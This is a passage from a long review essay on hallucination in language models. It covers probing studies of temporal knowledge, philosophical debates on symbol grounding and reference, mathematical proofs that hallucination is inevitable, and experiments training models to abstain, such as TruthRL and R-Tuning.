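Gurnee and Tegmark then tested the probe on names they had held back. It accounted for 78.5% of the variation in death years for the smallest model and 83.5% for the largest. They also withheld whole centuries while fitting the probe, to check whether the activations only sort people into centuries and the probe learns the order of the centuries from its training labels. For the largest model, the error rose only from 0.115 to 0.119, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5.

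A model that has learned only from text therefore contains information about the order in which historical figures lived. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe can't show that the model uses this information when it writes. They also found single neurons that respond to dates, and altered neurons to check that the model relies on them.

More recent evidence also suggests that models use such information. In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 15,000 questions about dates and times in five languages. In English and Chinese, models whose activations arranged calendar values more neatly along a line tended to answer better, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.75. The correlation was 0.44 in German, 0.34 in Arabic and only 0.10 in Hausa. Bhatia and colleagues stress that these are correlations and leave open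 whether the arrangement causes the better answers.

None of this rules out the Galileo story. A model may hold both men's dates and still not use them when a question assumes the two met. Ackermann and Emanuilov themselves observe that the model often gives the right dates when asked directly, which fits this description well. But then the model has the knowledge and the prompt fails to bring it out, which Kim and colleagues would call a semantic illusion. Better prompts or further training could plausibly help with that, whereas they would have nothing to work with if the space did not encode time at all.

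### Can words learned from text refer to the world?

The premise that tokens refer only to tokens is part of an older debate. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything. He argued that someone who knows no Chinese can't learn it from a Chinese dictionary alone, because each definition leads only to more symbols. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem, and a model that has learned only from text seems to face it in an extreme form.

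In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue in detail that models get around the symbol grounding problem and never solve it. People who write that snow is white have usually seen and touched snow, and others can ask them to justify what they say. A model learns patterns in what such people write. When it produces "Paris is the capital of France", a human reader has to connect the sentence to the city. Floridi and colleagues say that models re-quote human language and depend on the grounding provided by the people who wrote it. In their view, cameras and robot arms don't change this, because the model still receives digital representations and has no experience.

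They conclude that hallucination is inevitable, and they give it a formal definition. Suppose a person in situation h has a question. P_human(h) is the set of propositions that an ideally careful person could draw from reliable human-written content. P_AI(h) is the set that a user draws from the model's reply. The reply is sound if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

and any proposition in the first set but not in the second is a hallucination. For example, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a refund policy that the airline did not have. The reply would have failed the test even if it had also stated the real policy.

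This definition is useful, but it doesn't establish that hallucination is inevitable. Floridi and colleagues assume in their diagram that people have a link to the world through experience and the model does not, but they say this link plays no part in their analysis of hallucination. The human side of the comparison also relies on written content, so a person can meet the standard by reading the airline's policy. Nothing in the formula prevents an ungrounded system from meeting the same standard, and Floridi and colleagues expect models to do so where the training texts are accurate, consistent and plentiful.

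Their definition also counts some true statements as failures. If the customer service chatbot at Klarna, a payments company, correctly explains how to write Python code, the answer counts as a failure because nothing in the company's documents supports it.

Their formalism does yield one limit that has nothing to do with grounding. People in different situations may type the same prompt c, and a reply that is safe for all of them can contain only what holds in every one of those situations:

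safe(c) = the intersection of P_human(h) over all situations h that lead to the prompt c.

If a question about a dose leaves out the patient's age, very little may be safe to say. A human expert given the same typed question would face the same limit and would probably ask for the age.

Other philosophers think reference is much easier to achieve. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Mandelkern and Linzen imagine a student called Luke who reads one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which falsely credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" must refer to Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same letters in the sand would have said nothing about anyone.

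Luke has no experience of Peano and no substantial accurate beliefs about him, but he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself. Similarly, many people can't tell an elm from a beech but still refer to beeches when they say "beech", because they defer to people who can. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's training texts come with the same kind of history. Even if the model can't access that history, it may be enough to connect the model's words to things.

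It is harder to say whether a model belongs to a language community, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave the question open. Membership may require at least an implicit intention to use a word as others do. Millière and Buckner report that the philosopher Gary Ostertag has raised this as a difficulty, because it is unclear whether models can form such intentions. Steffen Koch replies that a model's design already ensures that it continues earlier usage, and Jessica Pepp replies that people can pass on a name without intending anything.

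Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians*, require even less for a model's words to refer to things. A printed copy of a name refers because a causal chain connects it to an original, and they argue that a model's output can refer in the same derivative way. Even an n-gram model, a primitive program that picks each word from statistics about the few words before it, could then produce words that refer. They also raise a problem for their own view. Models seem able to coin names for new things, such as part of a picture they have just drawn in text characters, and these names have no original from which to inherit their reference.

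These arguments concern the words a model produces. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière turn to its internal states, and argue that a state represents something in the world if it meets two conditions. The state must carry information about that thing, possibly through a long causal chain, and a selection process must have preserved the state because carrying that information helped the system succeed. A model's states meet the first condition through text, because people who live in the world wrote it. They can meet the second when post-training rewards factual accuracy, because success then depends on how things are, and training preserves the states that help the model give true answers.

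Floridi and colleagues object that any such link is second-hand, since the model only detects patterns in what grounded people wrote. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that people also learn about quarks and ancient cities from books and instruments, though they admit that a model's complete dependence on others is a substantial difference. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (Cojocariu, 2026) agrees with them that a direct link between representation and thing is the only kind of grounding that matters here, but argues that the problem remains unsolved. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) suggests that if models refer at all, they must do so through relations among their internal states. If so, relations between tokens could be how a model refers to things, rather than an obstacle to reference.

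The case that a model's words refer is fairly strong, because it requires nothing of the model that it doesn't require of Luke. The case about internal states is less certain and depends on what post-training does to a particular model. But neither would show that a model is reliable. Luke's word refers to Peano, but his statement is still false. If Lederman and Mahowald are right, an n-gram program's words refer too, yet nobody should trust it for medical advice. Conversely, Floridi and colleagues deny that models have any grounding but expect them to be right about many things. Lack of reference therefore can't explain hallucination by itself. It matters more whether a model has internal states that differ between true and false statements, and whether its output depends on them.

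### Predictions that could separate the accounts

The ontological claim is useful to an engineer only if it predicts something that other explanations do not. Ackermann and Emanuilov say that tests could refute their predictions. They expect errors to cluster where an answer depends on one of the structures Heidegger described.

| What the model lacks | Predicted error | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
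| A sense of time | Anachronisms, events in the wrong order | Questions about historical order |
| Mood | Sudden changes of tone | Long texts that need a steady tone |
| A practical sense of objects | Absurd uses of things | Matching tools to tasks |
| A stable web of relations | Objects that change place or owner | Tracking objects over several sentences |
| A place in history and culture | Views that don't fit the setting | Prompts set in a particular time and place |
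| Contact with facts | Plausible inventions | Telling fact from fiction |

They give seven GPT-4 replies as illustrations. In one, Marie Curie discovers nuclear fission in 1950. In another, a flashlight is on the shelf next to the batteries, although it was in a drawer in the prompt. A single reply to each prompt shows that such errors can happen, but not how often or whether they cluster. Several prompts are also story openings. A character who finishes his coffee, picks up a vacuum cleaner and goes to the opera is behaving oddly, but his behavior contradicts no fact or document. GPT-4 also dates from 2023 and is far behind current models.

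A bigger problem is that rival accounts predict many of the same errors. For example, in one GPT-4 reply, a boy in East Berlin learns that capitalism is the best path forward. Ackermann and Emanuilov themselves attribute this to the dominance of Western views in the training data.

A researcher would have to hold the data constant to separate the accounts. For example, they could ask about people whom the training texts discuss equally often, using some questions that depend on the order of events and others that do not. The September version of the theory predicts more errors on the first kind, while an account based only on missing data predicts roughly equal rates. The December version also predicts roughly equal rates because it places its boundaries in sparse regions. This makes it hard to distinguish from the data account, which Ackermann and Emanuilov had called incomplete.

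Results from Bhatia and colleagues give some support to explanations based on data. Phi-4 Mini answered 66.3% of their questions correctly in English but only 28.7% in Hausa. The web collection they used to compare languages contains about 300 gigabytes of English and 0.3 of Hausa. In Hausa, the models that broke dates into the most awkward fragments did worst at date arithmetic, with a correlation of −0.97. The architecture is the same in both languages, so a missing sense of time can't explain the gap. It could still explain some of the errors in English, and the questions were about dates, not historical narratives.

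Ackermann and Emanuilov would prefer to run their tests on base models, without retrieval or reinforcement learning. This would isolate the effect of pretraining but also remove the training that teaches a model to say "I don't know". A poor result would then show only the limits of pretraining, not those of the transformer. If every improvement in a finished model counts as scaffolding, no finished model could be evidence against the theory.

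Millière and Buckner describe a method that could test the claim more directly. If a model writes "are" after a singular subject, a researcher can use a probe to check whether the activations wrongly encode the subject as plural, then alter only that part of the activations. If the model then writes "is", the wrong encoding probably caused the error. A similar test on the Galileo prompt could show whether the model encodes the wrong dates, encodes the right dates but doesn't use them, or encodes no usable dates at all. Only the last result would fit the idea of a flat space.

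### From new architectures to outside checks

Ackermann and Emanuilov have changed their minds about the remedy. In September they wanted architectures that could verify, defer or abstain by themselves rather than "relying on external filters". They suggested building the order of time, causal regularities and the uses of objects into these architectures, and training models with objectives that reward withholding an answer. They described layers of outside tools as brittle and compared them to the expert systems of the 1970s.

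By December they held that only external validation and abstention can eliminate hallucination, though they had earlier said that this kind of outside layer could only mask the fault. In between, they had tested such a check, the Licensing Oracle, which compares a model's claims with a structured database and blocks those it can't confirm. They had also recommended training that rewards abstention, but now said it could at best reduce symptoms without addressing the cause.

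Ackermann and Emanuilov describe the check as an addition to the architecture, and in both papers they say a transformer cannot be reliable on its own. The two positions are therefore closer than they look, but someone who rents a model can use only the second remedy.

The new remedy also gives a reason to doubt the premise about tokens. A database entry that gives the length of a river consists of symbols, just as a sentence about the river does. If the entry can ground a claim because people compiled it carefully, then the human origin of symbols matters, and it should matter for the training texts too. A database does have the clear advantage that a simple program can detect when an entry is missing, but this comes from orderly record-keeping, not closer contact with the world. Floridi and colleagues are more consistent. They treat search results and databases as more human content for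 the model to draw on and deny that these solve the grounding problem, but still recommend verification.

Success with a database can't justify the word "only" either. If a check stops every false answer about rivers, checking is sufficient for those questions. Showing that it is necessary would require proving that no amount of training could do the same.

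## What the mathematical proofs show

Several papers offer proofs that hallucination is inevitable. Most apply to any program, not just transformers, so they do not depend on the ontological claim. People mostly disagree about the proofs' definitions and assumptions, because some of the theorems concern errors that users are unlikely to meet.

### A function built to defeat every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reduce the world to a function f. For every input string s, f(s) is the only correct output. They treat a language model as a computable function, meaning a program that always stops and returns an output, and they train it on a stream of examples (s₀, f(s₀)), (s₁, f(s₁)) and so on. Write hᵢ for the model after i examples. The model hallucinates with respect to f if

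for every i there is some s with hᵢ(s) ≠ f(s).

Hallucination here means failing to reproduce a computable function exactly, however long the training lasts. One wrong output among infinitely many inputs is enough.

The proof uses diagonalization, a technique that Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. One list contains every training stage of every model, labeled M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on, and another contains every possible question. A table then shows each model's answer to each question. The answers below are invented.

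| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| M₀ | **yes** | no | yes |
| M₁ | no | **no** | yes |
| M₂ | yes | yes | **yes** |
| f | no | yes | no |

The function f is defined to differ from every answer on the diagonal. M₀ is therefore wrong about s₀, M₁ about s₁, and so on, so no model in the list reproduces f. The function is computable because we can find f(s₂), for example, by running M₂ on s₂ and returning a different answer. If answers can be any string, we can also choose f(sₙ) to differ from the answers that all the models from M₀ to Mₙ give to sₙ, which makes each model wrong on infinitely many questions.

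The list can include every model whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, and Xu and colleagues put all existing models in this class. It can also contain just one model, so for any computable model, there is some computable function that it gets wrong on infinitely many inputs.

The proof starts with the models and builds f from their answers. It does not show that models must fail on a function that people care about, such as the one that gives each person's date of birth. A plain table could store any finite list of birthdays without error. Xu and colleagues argue that the result carries over to real models because the formal world in their proof is part of the real one. That shows that any given model gets some function wrong, but not that anyone will ask about that function.

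Xu and colleagues also list more natural tasks that are too hard to compute. For example, there are 2ⁿ strings of length n made from two characters, which is over a quadrillion when n is 50. No existing model could list them all for every n. A model that replies that the list is too long misleads nobody, but the formal definition still counts this reply as a hallucination, because the only correct output is f(s), the full list. In their discussion, however, they accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. On that view, the diagonal argument applies only once the model answers some question outside its training data.

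### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suppose a user picks the whole number i with probability (1/2)ⁱ, and a model is wrong about every number above 10. The model is wrong about infinitely many numbers, but the user picks one of them only about once in a thousand tries.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, turn this observation into a reply to the diagonal argument. They measure the probability that a question drawn from some distribution gets an unacceptable answer. They prove that, given enough examples, one training method can bring this probability arbitrarily close to zero, whatever the truth is and whatever people ask. This is consistent with a stronger version of the diagonal result, which they also prove: there is a single set of truths for which every computable model hallucinates on infinitely many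 inputs.

The proof uses an impractical method that memorizes every question and answer in the training data and returns an empty string for any other question. With enough data, the training set contains almost every question a user is likely to ask. The theorem assumes that the training answers are always acceptable and that the training questions come from the same distribution as users' questions. In the worst case, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 200 trillion possible ten-character strings.

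Suzuki and colleagues accept that the amount of data can be huge. They argue that the hallucinations that cause trouble in practice result from the data or the algorithm, including limits on computing time, and that the diagonal argument does not explain them. This is convincing, but it is less reassuring about safety, because the probability is an average over all questions and a rare emergency may be among the small share on which the model still hallucinates.

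*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) also distinguishes the number of errors from their rate. An algorithm sees an endless series of valid strings from an unknown language, which belongs to a known collection, and must produce new ones. For some collections, no algorithm can ever stop making errors, but one can reduce their rate to zero. Other collections require a higher error rate, and for some, no algorithm can keep the rate below 100%. These hard collections must be too large to list one language after another, because Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed in 2024 that an algorithm can eventually stop making errors for any collection that can be listed.

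### Why a base model invents birthdays

Kalai and colleagues bound how often base models make errors. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. The training data come from a distribution p over valid texts only. The model gives each text x a probability p̂(x), and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to errors.

They compare this with the task of judging whether a given text is valid. Half of the test texts come from the training distribution, and half are errors drawn at random, each equally likely. Any language model can serve as the judge. If p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the rule is to call the text valid, and otherwise to call it an error. Let err_iiv be the share of test texts that this rule gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Then

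err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, is the absolute difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to A, the set of texts above the threshold.

The judge can make two kinds of mistake, and the proof deals with each in turn.

1. It calls an error valid. The test draws any given error with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model produces this one with probability above 1/|E|. Mistakes like this therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.
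2. It calls a valid text an error. Let B be the set of texts at or below the threshold. The test draws a valid text from B with probability p(B)/2. The model gives B a total probability of at least p(B) − δ. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, because there are |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|, goes to errors.

Adding the two gives the bound. A model that cannot distinguish valid texts from errors will generate errors unless δ is large. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model gave the texts in A too much total probability, scaling that probability down would fit the training data better, so training would push it down. A model with a small δ is calibrated in a fairly weak sense.

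Birthdays are a clear case because they follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that it has not seen. Alan Turing found that the share of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once is close to the probability that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data concern people whose birthday appears only once, then roughly 20% of further birthday questions will concern people whose birthday is not in the data. The model could have memorized the birthdays that appear once, but their share of the data indicates how many others are missing.

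Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, sr. If N is the number of training examples and |E_c| is the number of possible wrong answers to question c, then with a probability of at least 99%

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

A birthday question has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is 0.5%. With sr = 20%, δ = 0 and 100 million examples, the model must err on at least 18% of all questions, counting those it declines. With one million examples the bound falls to 7.7%, and with ten thousand it is negative, so it rules out no error rate. The usual summary, that the model errs on at least 20% of birthdays, is therefore an approximation for very large datasets. The bound cannot be much higher, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated method whose error rate barely exceeds sr.

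A model may have the facts it needs and still fail to tell valid texts from errors. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. A better model can remove that kind of error, but it cannot work out a missing fact such as a person's birthday.

Kalai and colleagues hold that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. This is consistent with the bound because the program is badly calibrated. Its replies contain far more abstentions than the training texts, which makes δ large.

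### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain in the same way. Kalai and colleagues also claim that most tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" may score lower than a passable answer that contains hallucinations. Developers who choose between models by these scores will tend to favour the ones that guess. Such scoring also rewards guessing by models that can search for documents, whenever the search finds nothing useful.

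Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target t to each question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability q can expect to score

q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t.

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper lists the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% confident would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain. At 80% it would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it should answer. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5 and 9 points for t = 0.9, while t = 0 gives ordinary grading.

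Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, but test instructions seldom state the penalty. When the confidence target t is explicit, a single model can do best at every target by answering only when its confidence exceeds t. When the target is hidden, developers have to guess how cautious the model should be. Kalai and colleagues also want these targets in the main benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench, because a few separate hallucination tests would not outweigh all the tests that reward guessing. Because the rule relies on the model's own confidence, a model that is 90% sure of an invented date will still give it when t is 0.75.

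### Unseen facts and limited memory

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a developer cannot avoid hallucination just by giving up calibration. They start from an earlier model by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in which a statement is a fact if the source of the training data could have produced it. There are at most K facts. U is the set of statements that do not appear in the training data. Given the data, every statement in U is equally likely to be a fact.

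The chance that any particular unseen statement is a fact is then at most K/|U|. If a model gives unseen statements a total probability of g(U), which Das and Srivastava call its innovation rate, its hallucination rate is on average at least

g(U) · (1 − K/|U|).

False statements vastly outnumber facts, so K/|U| is tiny and nearly everything new the model produces is a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala needed a further assumption to keep their bound useful for very large datasets. Das and Srivastava show that more data cannot remove hallucination as long as the model produces unseen statements.

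The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is reasonable for phone numbers, but wrong for arithmetic and anything else a model can infer from what it has read. The theorem therefore applies to arbitrary facts, and its conclusion does not hold for a model that repeats only what it has seen and otherwise abstains.

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, explain why a model may fail at even that. In their setting, the training data are perfect, and any statement that the model has not seen counts as false. The model only has to remember which statements were in the data. But its memory is limited, and the facts are scattered among a vast number of plausible falsehoods. If the model gives every statement a confidence score, the least memory it needs per fact is

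KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N) bits,

where μ_K is the distribution of scores on facts and μ_N the distribution on falsehoods. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are. For a model that accepts every fact and also a share ε of the falsehoods, this equals log₂(1/ε). Each halving of the false acceptances costs one more bit for every fact, and no finite number of bits brings them to zero.

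With the same memory, a stricter threshold accepts fewer falsehoods but rejects more facts. By the same formula, a model with about 4.6 bits per fact can accept every fact if it also accepts 4% of falsehoods. It can reduce the falsehoods to 1% if it also rejects 20% of the facts. Guo and Li also find that, under the usual training loss, the best use of limited memory is to give some falsehoods the same high confidence as the facts. They saw this tendency in small transformers trained on random strings and in pretrained models fine-tuned on invented ID numbers and real ISBNs.

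Guo and Li argue that even models with billions of weights can run out of room for facts, because arbitrary facts compete for space with grammar and reasoning, which reduce the training loss more. Fine-tuning on the facts can give them more room. Retrieval removes the limit by storing the facts outside the model.

### The price of abstaining

A system that always abstains never hallucinates, so we should judge a system by how many questions it can answer without ever being wrong. Imamura (2026) proves a limit on this for mathematics in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*. The limit applies to any consistent formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic. A program that always stops and answers "yes", "no" or "abstain" cannot answer "yes" to every statement the theory proves and "no" to every statement it refutes, whatever it does with other statements.

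If such a program existed, the statements it answers "yes" to would form a computable set that contains all of A and none of B. Logicians have known since the 1950s that no computable set does this. Any program that always stops and is never wrong must therefore abstain on some statements that the theory can settle.

If the program does not have to stop, it can search through all possible proofs and answer only when it finds one. Such a program is never wrong and settles everything in A and B, but it runs forever on the rest. The limit also disappears for simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition only. It does not apply to facts such as birthdays or drug doses, which a program can look up in a finite list. As Imamura says, the theorem is not an estimate of how often real models hallucinate.

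### Limits on automatic detection

A filter also has to recognise false statements before it can block them. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask when a program can learn to detect hallucination. In their setup, the true statements form an unknown set K, which is one of a list of candidate sets. The detector sees true statements one at a time and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. It must eventually settle on the right answer about whether the model produces anything outside K.

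Karbasi and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when a program could work out which candidate is K. With only true examples to learn from, that is usually impossible, as E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier. Suppose the candidates are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, together with the set of all whole numbers, and that the model produces every whole number. An opponent shows the detector the number 1 over and over until it reports a hallucination, as it eventually must in case K is {1}. The opponent then adds 2 and repeats both numbers until the detector reports a hallucination again, then adds 3, and so on. In the long run the opponent shows every whole number, so K is the full set and the model makes no errors, but the false alarms never stop. (The paper's own illustration, which uses the multiples of each whole number, does not work, because the greatest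 common divisor of the examples eventually identifies the right set.)

If the detector also sees false statements labelled as false, detection becomes possible for every list of candidates. The detector only has to check whether the model would produce any of the statements labelled false. If the model hallucinates, such a statement will eventually turn up. The theorem assumes that every possible statement eventually appears with a correct label, and it sets no limit on how long this takes. The detector also judges the model as a whole, whereas an output-side guardrail has to judge a single answer immediately. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels a detector needs and what happens if some are wrong. The result gives engineers a good reason to train detectors on errors as well as true statements, but it does not predict how well any detector will do.

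### Adding a checker

If the checker is also a program, it and the model together form one larger program. The diagonal argument therefore applies to the pair if the checker's only information about f comes from the examples the model learned from. Xu and colleagues draw the same conclusion about groups of models and about models that review their own answers. But they say their theorem does not apply when a system has another source of information about f, such as a database. The proof starts with a fixed system and then constructs an f that the system gets wrong. That order is impossible when the system includes a database compiled from f, because f must exist before the database does.

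The other results differ in whether they still apply once there is a checker.

| Result | Does it limit a model with a checker? |
|---|---|
| Error bound for base models (Kalai and colleagues) | Hardly. Blocking errors makes the combined system less calibrated, so δ grows and the bound weakens. |
| Grading that rewards guessing (Kalai and colleagues) | Yes. A test that gives no credit for abstaining gives none for a blocked answer. |
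| Unseen statements (Das and Srivastava) | Not if the checker blocks them or has independent evidence about them. |
| Limited memory (Guo and Li) | Yes, if the checker uses only the model's scores. No, if it has its own record of the facts. |
| Cost of abstaining (Imamura) | Yes, for any checker that is a program and must stop, but only in fields such as arithmetic. |
| Learning to detect errors (Karbasi and colleagues) | It limits the checker itself, if the checker learns only from true examples. |

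Most of these limits do not apply when a checker has its own record of the facts and that record covers the claim being checked. This is a stronger argument for outside information than for filters, because retrieval can give the model the same record before it answers.

None of the theorems proves that a checker is necessary for ordinary facts. A model that learned to abstain whenever it had not seen a person's birthday would escape the bound for base models, just as a filtered model does. Guo and Li show that such a model would either need enough memory to distinguish the birthdays it has seen from the rest or have to decline to give some that it knows. Experiments are needed to determine how closely training can approach this behavior.

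## Training the model to be right or to abstain

Developers can train a model on correct answers, on examples of saying "I don't know", or with a reward that scores both truth and abstention. Training on correct answers alone can make hallucination worse. Training that rewards abstention sharply reduces wrong answers, and in the best experiments the model loses few correct answers.

### Fine-tuning on facts

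Supervised fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a small set of chosen examples.

1. The developer collects questions and pairs each with its correct answer.
2. The model computes a probability for every token of that answer.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise those probabilities, then moves on to the next example.

This procedure ignores whether the model had already learned the answer. If it had, the example trains it to recall that answer. Otherwise, the example trains it to state something it has no basis for, and it may learn to make unsupported claims in general as well as learning the fact.

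Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tested this in 2024 on Google's PaLM 2. They sorted questions by whether the model could already answer them, then fine-tuned copies of the model on mixtures with different shares of new facts. The copies learned new facts more slowly than familiar ones. As they learned the new facts, they gave more wrong answers to other questions, including ones the original model could answer. Stopping training early avoided most of the added errors, because by then the model had learned few of the new facts.

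Later work by Katie Kang and colleagues traced the harm to the answers that developers attach to unfamiliar questions in the training examples. If those answers are confident, the fine-tuned model tends to guess confidently on other unfamiliar questions, and if they are "I don't know", it tends to say that.

More recently, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on correct answers to questions from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and tested it on CRAG and three similar benchmarks. When the model had no documents to read, fine-tuning raised the share of questions it got wrong from 53.1% to 75.2%. The model stopped abstaining entirely, which accounts for about two thirds of the increase. The rest came from questions it had previously answered correctly.

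Wei and colleagues think the cause is training on answers the model did not know, which agrees with Gekhman's result. But they did not separate known facts from new ones in this test, and the training may have done other damage. The same model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 83.0% to 16.3%. Missing facts can hardly explain that drop, but training on answers without reasoning may have taught the model to skip the steps needed to solve the problems. When Wei and colleagues instead trained the model on its own written reasoning, ending in "I don't know" for questions it could not answer, the math score fell only to 79.5%.

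This risk matters to any company that fine-tunes a small model on its own facts, as Ackermann and Emanuilov did with Google's Gemma models in their study of the Licensing Oracle.

### Fine-tuning to say "I don't know"

A developer can use the same procedure to teach abstention by changing the answers in the training set. Wei and colleagues tested one version, called R-Tuning.

1. They put each training question to the model 256 times, with random draws.
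2. If none of the 256 answers was right, they replaced the correct answer in the training set with "I don't know". The other questions kept their answers.
3. They fine-tuned the model on the mixture.

On average over the four benchmarks, Llama's wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 33.5% of all questions, but its correct answers also fell, from 32.1% to 19.9%. The model also became more cautious on questions unrelated to the training. It abstained on 91.3% of the grade-school math problems and got only 2.4% right.

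One weakness is that the labels are fixed before training begins, but training changes which questions the model can answer. Another is that a single lucky guess counts as knowledge. A model that picked birthdays at random would have about a 50% chance of guessing the right one at least once in 256 tries. If it did, the training set would keep the real date as the answer, which is the kind of unfamiliar fact that Gekhman and colleagues found harmful to train on.

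### Rewarding truth and abstention

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the better ones more likely, so the result depends on what counts as better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that people prefer. In tests by Wei and colleagues, it reduced Llama's wrong answers on CRAG, the source of the training questions, but increased them on the other three benchmarks.

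Their own method, TruthRL, uses a reward with three values:

r = +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention, −1 for a wrong answer.

Training then takes four steps.

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. An automatic grader gives each answer i its reward rᵢ.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards).
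4. Training makes answers with a positive Aᵢ more likely and answers with a negative Aᵢ less likely.

Suppose the model writes four answers, of which three are wrong and one is "I don't know". The rewards are −1, −1, −1 and 0, so the abstention gets +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. The model becomes more likely to abstain on questions like this one. Now suppose two answers are right, one is wrong and one is an abstention. Each right answer gets +0.90, the abstention −0.30 and the wrong answer −1.51, so the model becomes less likely to abstain. It therefore learns to say "I don't know" mainly on questions it would otherwise usually get wrong.

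With a two-valued reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, all four replies in the first group would get the same reward. Every Aᵢ would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from its one honest reply.

The table shows Llama's averages over the four benchmarks when it had no documents to read. The abstentions are calculated as the remainder.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
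|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning to say "I don't know" | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The three-valued reward and R-Tuning produced nearly the same number of abstentions, but the model trained with the reward kept 11 points more of its correct answers because it was better at declining questions it would have gotten wrong. If the original model had declined more questions at random until it reached the same abstention rate, its correct answers would have dropped to about 19%. The results were less favorable for a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, whose wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9% and whose correct answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6%.

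The caution did not spread to arithmetic this time. Llama abstained on only 2.7% of the grade-school math problems and scored 84.6%, slightly higher than before training.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining on CRAG, with documents supplied. A reward of 0 gave 56.6% correct answers and 19.4% wrong ones. Raising it to +0.5 reduced wrong answers to 15.8% but also reduced correct ones to 50.5%. Lowering it to −0.5 increased correct answers by only about one percentage point, while wrong answers rose to 26.9%.

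The trained model still got 20.5% of all questions wrong, which is poor for any serious use. About 40% of the answers it attempted were wrong, partly because the reward makes answering worthwhile whenever the model has a better than even chance of being right.

### Setting the price of an error

A larger penalty makes the model more cautious. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, replaced the −1 for a wrong answer with −λ, where the developer chooses λ. A model that is right with probability q then gains from answering only if

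q > λ / (1 + λ),

which is the confidence-target rule of Kalai and colleagues in another form. The threshold is 50% for λ = 1 and about 91% for λ = 10.

They used different penalties to train copies of Qwen3.5-4B on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. Some of the figures below are calculated from the ones they report.

| Penalty λ | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
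|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

Raising the penalty for wrong answers from zero to λ = 1 removes about five wrong answers per 100 questions and loses one right answer. Raising it from 1 to 10 removes another 3.5 wrong answers but loses about 25 right ones, or seven for each error avoided. The second increase is worthwhile if a mistake is ten times as bad as a correct answer is good, but not if it drives users to a less careful source.

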